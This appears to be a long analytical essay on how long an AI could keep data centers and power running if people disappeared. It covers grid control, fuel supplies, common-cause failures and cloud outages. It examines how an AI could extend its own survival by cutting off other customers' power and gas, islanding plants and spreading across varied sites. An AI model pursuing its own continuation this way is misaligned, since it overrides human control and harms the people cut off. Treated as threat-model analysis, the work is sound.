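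Control center work is almost entirely decisions and commands. If plant operators split their time evenly between the control board and the plant floor (a guess), decisions and commands make up 66 percent of the operating work in Tallahassee and 59 percent in Grand Island. The share is much smaller when repair crews are included. Grand Island had about 140 electricity and water employees living at its sites or on call at home. If the 35 operators are among them, their decisions and commands make up about 15 percent of the utility's work. Some of the other employees have desk jobs, so the actual share is higher, but probably still under half.

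### Who had to stay on site in 2020

The pandemic showed which of this work could be done remotely. About 90 percent of the staff at the grid operator PJM worked remotely from 13 March 2020, according to PJM's *2020 in Review*. Control room operators and the information technology, security and facility teams still came in. NERC's *Pandemic Response* (2021) describes utilities across the industry limiting on-site staff at plants, control centers and field service centers to essential workers.

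New York's grid operator, NYISO, went further and had 37 volunteers live at its two control centers for eight weeks. NYISO's *Keeping the Lights on in Unprecedented Times* (2026) lists 31 operators, two managers, two facilities workers and two caterers. Only seven of the 37 were on duty at a time, according to Daily Energy Insider's *In isolation, NYISO volunteers work to keep power running*. Demand peaked at around 15,000 MW, or about 2,000 MW for each person on duty.

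An AI that can run many copies of itself could therefore handle the volume of decisions in a control room, but it might lack the skill. The Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council (ESCC), which links the power industry with the federal government, stressed that control room staff take a long time to train and that plant workers have years of experience with the systems of one plant. An AI would have only the part of that knowledge that people had written down or sensors had recorded.

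ESCC's *Assessing and Mitigating the Novel Coronavirus (COVID-19)* advised utilities to separate staff who could work remotely from those who had to be at their control center desks. Operators and dispatchers belonged in the control room, while the people who write switching orders, for example, could often work from home. But the guide also covered operating from outside the control room. According to Electricity Forum, a trade site, it warned that some control center work can't move and that remote operation increases security risks. Grid operator PJM's *Best Practices for Control Centers to Limit the Spread of the Coronavirus* suggested preparing remote access to the control software and testing it while the control rooms still had staff. Some operators evidently stayed at their desks because of security rules, so staffing in 2020 understates how much of the work could be done remotely.

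Power plants are harder to run from elsewhere. *The Coronavirus Disease (COVID-19) Pandemic, Generation Plant Lessons Learned, and Utility Response* (2020), a report from EPRI, the power industry's research institute, describes the arrangements that plants made. Every plant treated its operators as essential. At one site the operators and coal-yard crews kept their normal rotation, while half the mechanics, electricians and engineers stayed home in alternate weeks. Maintenance staffing across the industry ranged from full crews to none. Many plants put off their spring overhauls until the fall.

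Routine maintenance can often wait for months, but coal handling can wait only about a day. The plants without maintenance crews are limited evidence that maintenance can wait, because mechanics could still come in from home when something broke, and operators still walked around checking the equipment for problems.

Low demand also pushed up the voltage on NYISO's grid, as it is expected to on a grid without people, and the operators had to concentrate on keeping the voltage within limits. An AI could do this by switching reactors and reducing plants' output, perhaps fast enough to have prevented the Spanish blackout.

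### Remote and automatic operation by 2026

Hydroelectric plants are the furthest along in remote control. In France, one center in Lyon controls all the plants on the Isère and Ain reservoirs, according to Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Automation*. River plants without a reservoir follow the flow of water, and others follow a program that operators can change remotely. Two Norwegian plants, Straumsmo and Innset, run with nobody on site, a manager at their owner, Statkraft, told ABB, which supplies their controls. Other countries are further behind. Russia opened its first remote control center for a chain of hydro plants in May 2026, covering three plants with a combined 55.4 MW (www1.ru's *Without a human at the controls* (2026)).

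Operators also start many small gas turbines remotely, because these plants run only when demand is high and a full-time crew would have little to do. Combined-cycle, coal and nuclear plants usually keep crews. During the pandemic, American regulators allowed longer shifts at nuclear plants, and they could have ordered a plant to shut down if it fell below its minimum staffing (PBS's *U.S. allowing longer shifts at nuclear plants in pandemic*).

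Some small data centers have no permanent staff and are visited by technicians when something breaks, but large AI sites normally have people there around the clock. Software already runs some of the cooling at these large sites. In 2018 Google reported that a program was directly adjusting the cooling in several of its data centers while staff supervised, saving about 30 percent of the energy used for cooling. At a 100 MW site that spends 15 MW on cooling, the same percentage would save 4.5 MW and make a 48-hour diesel supply last about two hours longer. An AI would gain more from the ability to restart pumps and chillers than from tuning them.

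Grid operators have adopted AI in their control rooms more slowly. In 2025 California's grid operator announced a trial of a program that reads reports of equipment outages and picks out the important ones, but people still act on them. Some robots can replace parts, but only parts designed for robots to handle. Tape libraries have used robotic arms for decades, and in 2018 Alibaba showed a robot that changes failed hard disks, but neither could replace a burst coolant hose. Robots able to do general manual work would remove most of the limits described below.

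### Shedding other loads to save fuel

An AI that only needed to keep its own data center running could disconnect other customers to save fuel for the plants that supply it. Una considered similar measures for human operators who had some warning of a disaster. They could cut off whole districts and divide the grid into islands, so that one failing plant would not bring down the rest. They could also run plants at low output and disable less important alarms that might otherwise shut a plant down.

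By one estimate, a coal plant running at low output could stretch 45 to 60 days of coal to six months or more. It would burn coal at a quarter to a third of the normal rate, about the lowest at which a large boiler burns steadily. But without bulldozer drivers to move coal from the stockpile, the plant has only the coal in its bunkers, which lasts two or three days at most.

The AI could gain more time from gas. The 100-kilometer pipe in the earlier example holds 1.5 million cubic meters of usable gas. A simple-cycle turbine supplying a 100 MW data center burns roughly 25,000 cubic meters an hour, so if it were the only customer, it could run for 60 hours on that section. A 1,000-kilometer pipeline could supply it for 25 days, even if no more gas came in.

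The compressors would matter less, too. In a given pipe, the difference between the squares of the pressures at the two ends grows with the square of the flow:

$$p_1^2 - p_2^2 \propto Q^2$$

The turbine takes 2.5 percent of the flow in a busy pipe, so the gas would lose less than a thousandth as much pressure to friction. It could travel the whole distance without compressors, as long as it can pass through the stopped stations. However, other customers' furnaces and boilers would keep drawing gas whenever their thermostats switched them on, so the AI would first have to close the valves to those customers, and not all of those valves accept remote commands.

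Idling the chips would also make a hydro plant's water last longer. The 88 MW plant described earlier would empty its reservoir in just under six days at full output. A data center with idle chips draws 23 MW, which takes 26 cubic meters of water a second, so the reservoir would last 22 days. If the river brought in 50 cubic meters a second, the reservoir would not run dry, and the plant could run until something broke.

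Shedding load also makes the grid harder to control. When the AI disconnects 1,000 MW of customers, plants must cut their output by 1,000 MW at nearly the same moment, or the frequency rises. Some plants can't reduce their output far. A typical large reactor produces about 1,000 MW and normally runs at full output, so an island serving only a 100 MW data center would be far too small for it.

Small islands also have little inertia. Suppose an island has four plants of 500 MW, each storing four seconds' worth of its output, and one trips. The frequency starts to fall by

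$$\frac{500 \times 60}{2 \times 6{,}000} = 2.5\ \text{Hz per second}$$

compared with about 0.01 Hz per second if the same plant trips on the whole Eastern Interconnection. An island is safe from a cascade that begins elsewhere, but it is much more vulnerable to its own failures. Large batteries could respond fast enough to help.

An island of small hydro units would probably last longest. Say it has ten, any three of which can carry the load, and each runs for 30 days on average before a fault that needs a visit. The time until only two are left averages

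$$30 \times \left(\frac{1}{10} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots + \frac{1}{3}\right) \approx 43\ \text{days}$$

This leaves out the lines and transformers between the plants and the data center, any of which could end the supply sooner.

### What a command cannot do

An AI could not remotely do manual work such as pushing coal onto a conveyor, emptying the water tank at a gas well or clearing branches from a hydro plant's intakes.

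Protection equipment often blocks commands on purpose. After a serious fault, such as a short circuit inside a transformer, a lockout relay holds the breakers open until somebody resets it, often by turning a handle at the substation. This prevents operators from re-energizing damaged equipment, which could start a fire. An AI would also lose the use of healthy equipment whenever a relay acted on a false reading. Some relays accept a remote reset, but resetting one without inspecting the equipment is risky.

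An AI also couldn't remotely operate equipment that workers had left under local control or locked off. Many breakers have a switch that workers set to "local" while they are nearby, which makes the breaker ignore the control center. Crews also padlock a machine's power supply in the off position before they repair it. This procedure is so important that EPRI found plants passing the lock boxes through plexiglass barriers to keep it going in 2020. Any machine under repair when people disappeared would stay off. In spring and fall, when plants schedule their overhauls, that could include entire power stations.

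An AI could not operate some systems remotely. American nuclear plants isolate the systems that control and protect the reactor from outside networks, so an AI could keep the surrounding grid steady but could not dilute the boron in the cooling water or restart the reactor after a trip. At many data centers, someone has to switch from diesel back to grid power by hand.

### How much time each measure adds

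The next table combines these limits with the durations from earlier sections. Most of the figures are estimates, and they assume the equipment accepts remote commands.

| Measure | What lasts longer | Nobody sends commands | The AI sends commands | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule plants, reroute power, control voltage | A whole interconnection | About a day | Several days to two weeks | Coal and gas plants stop, lockouts accumulate |
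| Form a small island around hydro plants | Grid power for one site | About a day | Two to six weeks | Faults that need a visit |
| Turn coal plants down and answer alarms | Coal plants | 12 to 18 hours | 2 to 3 days | Empty bunkers |
| Cut off other gas customers | Gas supply | 1 to 3 days | One to four weeks | Falling pressure or a turbine fault |
| Restart stopped wind turbines | Wind farms | Half idle after 3 weeks | Half idle after 4 months | Repairs |
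| Switch off all but 100 servers | Diesel at a 100 MW site | 2 days | Up to 38 days | Empty tanks, unless the engines fail first |
| Restart pumps and chillers | Cooling after a power dip | Minutes to hours if the automatic restart fails | Weeks | Water, scale or broken parts |
| Renew internal certificates | Software that manages the servers | Up to a year | As long as the servers last | Hardware failures |

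The gains in different rows can't be added together. Four weeks of gas won't help if the turbine trips in the second week, and keeping coal plants running for three days matters little once the AI has cut demand enough to do without them.

Timing also limits the AI. Commands reach a substation only while its batteries and the network links work, which may be for as little as eight hours after a blackout. To form an island, the AI would have to choose its plants, shut off gas to other customers and disconnect the rest of the grid while the grid was still running. If the grid failed in the first few hours, as it might under bad conditions, most of the measures in the table would no longer be available, and the AI would have to rely on its own fuel tanks.

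## Whether running at many sites removes the single weak point

A large AI company runs its models in many buildings, often in several countries, so the last copy halts only when every site has stopped. One side of the online debate considers this decisive, arguing that AIs need only one working site to start again from, and that the world is large and gets more solar panels every year.

### One chip, one solar panel and two robots

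In the most concrete version of this argument, everyone on Earth dies at once. One AI, about as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann, is left running on a solar-powered chip and controlling two robots. Whenever the robots scavenge another chip and solar panel, the AI starts another copy of itself. If one robot breaks, the other repairs it. Solar cells work for 30 years and GPUs reportedly for decades, especially if they are kept clean and cool. The proponent therefore asked what would break within weeks or months.

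The opponent answered that the failure of power plants would halt the AI first. Grids would collapse within days, and the AI would have no electricity after two weeks at most. The opponent cited two Reddit threads, one of them from a forum on surviving zombies. The proponent replied that the story included a solar panel so that the AI wouldn't need a grid. Home solar systems often shut down when the grid does, but a good electrical engineer could get around that with the panel's own electronics, car batteries and some wire. The opponent had not realized that the panel was off the grid, and conceded that in that case an AI could slowly rebuild its supply chains.

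The concession was reasonable but narrow. The story depends on robots, which the AI doesn't have in the remote-only case, and one panel is far too little for a large model. A server with eight accelerators draws about 10 kW, or 240 kWh a day. With the winter sunshine assumed earlier for a solar campus, it needs 60 kW of solar capacity, or about 150 ordinary 400-watt panels. It also needs about 160 kWh of batteries to get through the night, roughly the capacity of two or three electric cars.

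Plenty of farms and warehouses have that many panels, but very few also have such a server on site, wired to keep running when the grid fails. The AI would also have to send its weights to the server while the network still worked. Sending 1,000 gigabytes takes 13 minutes over a 10-gigabit link but 22 hours over a 100-megabit one. Nobody knows how many places meet all these conditions.

### How much time extra sites buy

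Suppose an AI runs at *n* sites that fail independently, each at a constant rate and after an average time *T*. The waits between failures add up as they did for the diesel generators, so the expected time until the last site stops is

$$T_{\text{last}} = T\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{n}\right)$$

If sites fail independently at a constant rate and each lasts a time *T* on average, the last copy of the AI survives for an average of 2.9*T* with 10 sites, 5.2*T* with 100 and 7.5*T* with 1,000. Each tenfold increase in the number of sites adds about 2.3*T*. A training run that needs all *n* sites stops at the first failure, after *T*/*n* on average. With ten sites that last ten days each on average, the run stops after about one day and the last copy after about 29.

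The chance that some site lasts unusually long grows faster than the average does. If each site has only a 5 percent chance of lasting a month, the chance that at least one of a hundred does is

$$1 - 0.95^{100} \approx 99.4\%$$

This is the one-working-place argument in numbers, and it is correct as long as the sites really are independent.

For extra sites to add much time, their lifetimes must also vary widely, and fuel tanks limit that variation. If the grid has failed and every site has between 24 and 72 hours of diesel, spread evenly over that range, the longest-lasting of ten sites runs for 68 hours on average. The longest-lasting of a hundred runs for 71.5 hours, so ninety more data centers add less than four hours.

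### One event that stops every site

Common-cause failures do more damage to the argument. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of lecture slides, stress that such failures can cancel the benefit of redundancy. Suppose that, besides the sites' own failures, an event that stops all of them comes at a rate μ, or once every 1/μ on average. The expected time until the last site stops is then

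$$T_{\text{last}} = \frac{1}{\mu}\left[1 - \prod_{k=1}^{n} \frac{k}{k + \mu T}\right]$$

The product approaches zero as *n* grows, so the result rises toward 1/μ but never exceeds it. The table assumes that each site lasts ten days and that a shared event occurs once every 30 days on average.

| Number of sites | Last site stops, no shared event | Last site stops, with the shared event |
|---|---|---|
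| 1 | 10 days | 7.5 days |
| 10 | 29 days | 18 days |
| 100 | 52 days | 24 days |
| 1,000 | 75 days | 27 days |
| Unlimited | No limit | 30 days |

Engineers often estimate μ from β, the share of a component's failures that have a common cause. *The Beta Factor Method*, by the reliability software maker ReliaSoft, explains the calculation and lists heat, vibration, contamination and poor maintenance among the typical causes. If β is one half, a hundred sites last 1.98 times as long as one. If β is one tenth, they last 4.3 times as long, and no number of sites can last more than ten times as long.

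Values of β from a few percent to about a tenth are common for identical parts in industrial safety systems, but they come from equipment with people around it. The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, keeps a database of common-cause failures with Idaho National Laboratory, but it covers nuclear plants. Nobody has a comparable record for data centers, and β for abandoned ones is probably much higher.

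One reason is that redundancy normally relies on repair. Take two machines, either of which can do the job, that each fail once a year on average and take a day to fix. Both are down together only about once in

$$\frac{T^2}{2R} = \frac{365^2}{2 \times 1} \approx 66{,}600\ \text{days}$$

where *R* is the repair time. That is more than 180 years. If nobody fixes the first machine, both are down after 18 months on average. So the disappearance of repair crews is itself a shared cause. It stops no site on the first day, but every site starts running down from the same moment.

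### What supposedly separate sites have in common

*An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022), a paper on software in control systems, defines a common-cause failure as one with a shared cause and a coupling mechanism through which that cause affects several components. Couplings between data centers are easy to miss because the sites may be far apart and belong to different companies.

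| Shared cause | Sites that it links | What would separate them |
|---|---|---|
| One interconnection | Every site on that grid, including most sites beside power plants | A plant that can run without the grid |
| One gas system | Gas-powered campuses, and the gas plants that feed the grid | Fuel stored on site |
| One cooling design | Sites built from the same plans | Equipment and controls from different makers |
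| One type of accelerator | Every site that bought it | A mix of chips |
| The same software | Every site under one management system | Separately maintained versions |
| No repair crews | All of them | Robots that can do manual work |

The 48 contiguous American states have only three main power grids, so a hundred data centers spread across them depend on at most three. The gas supply also depends partly on these grids, since some compressors and many gas-processing plants use their electricity.

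Less obviously, separate sites can fail together because they share a design. In July 2024, about 60 data center connections in Northern Virginia left the grid at the same time. The individual losses ranged from 2 to 85 MW, according to Bauer, and no single site was large enough to matter much. They all dropped out because their backup systems reacted to the same voltage dips in much the same way. Power Magazine blames the industry for copying its reference designs from campus to campus.

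A fault in one chip model can affect every site that uses it. NVIDIA has found two firmware problems in its B200 GPU that can interrupt work, and Google Cloud's *Known issues* lists an uptime of more than 65 days as one sign of them. Google tells customers to reset the GPUs at least every 60 days. If a company's B200 servers all started at about the same time and nobody reset them, many could hang within the same few days, even if they had separate power supplies. An AI with remote access could reset its GPUs in batches.

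Faults spread fastest through software. Microsoft describes an incident that began on 30 September 2026, when a temporary hold on updates to its network gateways expired. The waiting updates resumed at almost the same time, the restarting gateways flooded the service that holds their settings, and customers in 33 named regions, from Chile to Japan, had trouble managing or reaching their systems. Nobody had to type a command that evening to set this off, so the same failure could happen in an unstaffed data center when a timer expired.

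Part of the recovery in this incident was automatic. After about 30 minutes without an answer, the gateways that had lost their connections fell back on the last settings they had stored, and the connections returned. The overloaded service recovered only after engineers removed an earlier change that had slowed it down. The day before, in Sweden, an automatic health check had made a different outage worse. It kept restarting computers that could not reach a database, although the database was healthy, until engineers rewrote the check almost six hours after the trouble began.

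### Cloud zones that failed together

Cloud companies have spent years trying to make their sites independent, so their outages are the best available test of whether that works. They group data centers into regions, each usually with three availability zones. Amazon promises that each zone has its own power, cooling and physical security, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Three cloud providers three outages*. A service with copies in all three zones should therefore keep running if any one of them fails.

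A failure at one site often leaves the others running. When a data center in Northern Virginia overheated in May 2026, the disruption was concentrated in one of Amazon's zones there, and Amazon's other regions stayed largely operational, according to International Business Times' *Is AWS Down Today?* (2026).

Lightning cut utility power to data centers in all three zones of Microsoft's West US 2 region on 29 May. According to Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026), the generators all started and powered the computers without interruption, but some cooling equipment faulted and locked itself out in more than one zone. The halls were heating up ten minutes after the power loss, and 16 minutes later servers, storage and network equipment began shutting themselves down in at least one data center in each zone.

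Staff started resetting chillers and coolers by hand within minutes, but the work took about an hour and a half and included several failed restarts. In its preliminary review, Microsoft blamed a systemic cooling fault and said the protection logic seems to have prioritized protecting the equipment over keeping it running. The three zones had separate generators and chillers, but the same storm covered them all and their cooling reacted in the same way. Without staff, those halls would have stayed hot and offline while their generators kept burning fuel. Other buildings in the region kept working, so a copy of the AI could still have run in many places.

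In the London failure of 20 October 2026, two redundant controllers in a single building failed together because they shared a design. Google Cloud (2026) explains that one of the building's two grid feeds was open for repairs when an underground cable fault cut the other. The controllers should have started the generators, but both ran the same program and read sensors on the grid side of the open breaker, where there was still voltage. They therefore registered a healthy supply and never sent the start signal. The batteries lasted a few minutes, and the halls lost power at 7:00 a.m.

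Before the batteries ran out, staff tried to move the load to another supply by remote command, but the controllers blocked that too, because of the same false reading. People had to switch the building to a standby grid connection, which took until 7:54. The controllers would probably have blocked an AI with remote control in the same way. The second controller was the same make and ran the same code, so it protected the site only against a controller breaking.

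The failure also affected the region's two other zones. Work from the failed zone moved to them automatically, and they soon ran short of capacity. Some of their services had also been relying on parts in the failed zone. The formula leaves out the way one zone's failure makes the others more likely to fail, because they take on its work. An AI could avoid this added load by not restarting the lost work elsewhere.

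Google Cloud (2023) says that its Paris region has three buildings with independent power, cooling and networks. The region still had a single weak point, because two of the three copies of a central database were in one building. The database needed two copies to agree before it accepted any change, a rule that stops separated parts of a system from contradicting each other. In April 2023 a cooling pipe leaked into a battery room in that building and started a fire, the fire marshal ordered the building shut, and the whole region lost its management services for more than 13 hours. Some functions failed worldwide because they needed an answer from every region.

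Copies of an AI that share one memory or make decisions jointly might need a majority of their sites running, unlike copies that work separately. With five sites, a group that needed a majority would stop making decisions when the third site halted, even though the other two could still run.

AI services have had outages of this kind. On the day of the West US 2 storm, but for unrelated reasons, requests to OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud failed intermittently across several regions for about seven and a half hours. A shared system for distributing the requests had run low on memory. Nothing in Microsoft's account suggests that the servers holding the models had broken. A wider outage, of Microsoft 365 on 12 and 13 November 2026, reached 74 countries and territories. CityNews' *The Outage Flu of 2026* (2026) traces it partly to a hidden defect in Windows.

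Sites probably fail together less often than this record suggests, because an outage confined to one building seldom gets a public report. Some of the failures also have human causes, which would disappear along with people. A repair to an optical device set off a five-hour network outage at Microsoft's West US region in July 2026 (Surfing Complexity, *Quick thoughts on Azure Regional Outage from July 23, ’26*, 2026). War is another such cause. In March 2026 drones damaged three Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, leaving two of Amazon's three zones in the Emirates badly impaired (Bloomberg, *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain*, 2026).

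But people also ended every one of these outages. Financial Express' *Microsoft, AWS, Google Cloud* (2026) cites a tracker that counted 18 major outages at four internet companies between January and 10 November 2026, or about one every 17 days. Without repairs, an outage of a few hours becomes permanent, and the losses accumulate.

### Five sites with five power supplies

The cloud regions that failed consisted of similar buildings. An AI might do better with sites that differ from one another. This example assumes five data centers, each with 8,000 servers, a 100 MW load and a different type of power supply. No one operates them, and none cuts its load. The operating times below are assumptions based on the durations in earlier sections.

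| Site | What ends it | Assumed life | Plausible range | Computing left afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas turbines on site, no diesel | Pressure falls in the pipeline | 2 days | Hours to a week | 80% |
| Public grid with diesel | Grid fails after a day, tanks empty two days later | 3 days | Hours to 6 days | 60% |
| Beside a nuclear plant, with diesel | Reactor stops when the grid does, tanks empty two days later | 3 days | Hours to 6 days, or weeks if the reactor keeps running | 40% |
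| Hydroelectric plant that can run alone | A blocked intake, a tripped turbine or a cooling fault | 20 days | 3 to 60 days | 20% |
| Solar panels with batteries | Inverters, controls or cooling | 120 days | A week to more than a year | None |

The nuclear site does worse than the online debate suggested, because a reactor normally shuts down when it loses the grid, and a 100 MW customer is far too small to keep it running. A 1,000 MW campus would be a better match, but it and the reactor would have to disconnect from the grid at exactly the right moment and then stay balanced, and few plants are set up for that. As things stand, the nuclear site and the grid site both stop on the day the grid fails.

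After three days, 60 percent of the computing is gone. After 20 days only the solar site still runs, and its output falls as its inverters fail. If that output falls steadily to half by day 120, the solar site does about three quarters of all the computing done after people disappear. The grid, nuclear and gas sites together do about 7 percent, although they hold three fifths of the servers.

Fifty more grid-and-diesel sites would change none of the later rows. A second solar site would add up to 60 days if the two failed independently and at random. Adding one new type of site would therefore do more to keep the last copy running than adding any number of sites of an existing type.

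The other four sites still have some value as insurance, because the solar site might fail early. Suppose the solar site has a 30 percent chance of stopping in the first week, perhaps because its batteries can't hold the frequency steady, and the hydro site has a 50 percent chance. If the failures are independent, the chance that both sites stop in the first week is 15 percent. If the same cooling controls or the same faulty update could stop both, that chance could be as high as 30 percent, and the hydro site would add no protection that week.

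The AI could perhaps keep the grid, nuclear and gas sites running for weeks by remotely switching off all but 100 servers at each site and cutting off the pipeline's other customers. Each site would then do about 1 percent of its normal computing, so the AI would have more places to survive but very little capacity to do anything.

### What survives is a copy

Running at many sites protects the last copy of the AI, which needs only one server at one site. It helps a training run much less. A run that spanned all five sites would stop on day 2, unless its developers had prepared it to continue without one of its groups of accelerators, as Meta's tests did on a smaller scale. Even then, it would shrink with every site it lost and halt completely when the fiber routes between the sites failed.

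A run confined to one site avoids that, and if the site failed, another could resume the run from a saved checkpoint. The solar site has 64,000 accelerators. At the round numbers used at the start, they could train the trillion-weight model in about 22 days of uninterrupted training, well within the site's assumed life. But the work would be interrupted. The batteries would have to carry the full load through every night and absorb training's power swings, and a few cloudy days would force the site to stop or slow down. The run would also have to go 22 days without a problem that needs the site's engineers, which has about a 30 percent chance at the rate Meta's staff had to step in during the training of Llama 3. An AI that could fix such problems itself would have better odds until the site ran out of spare servers.
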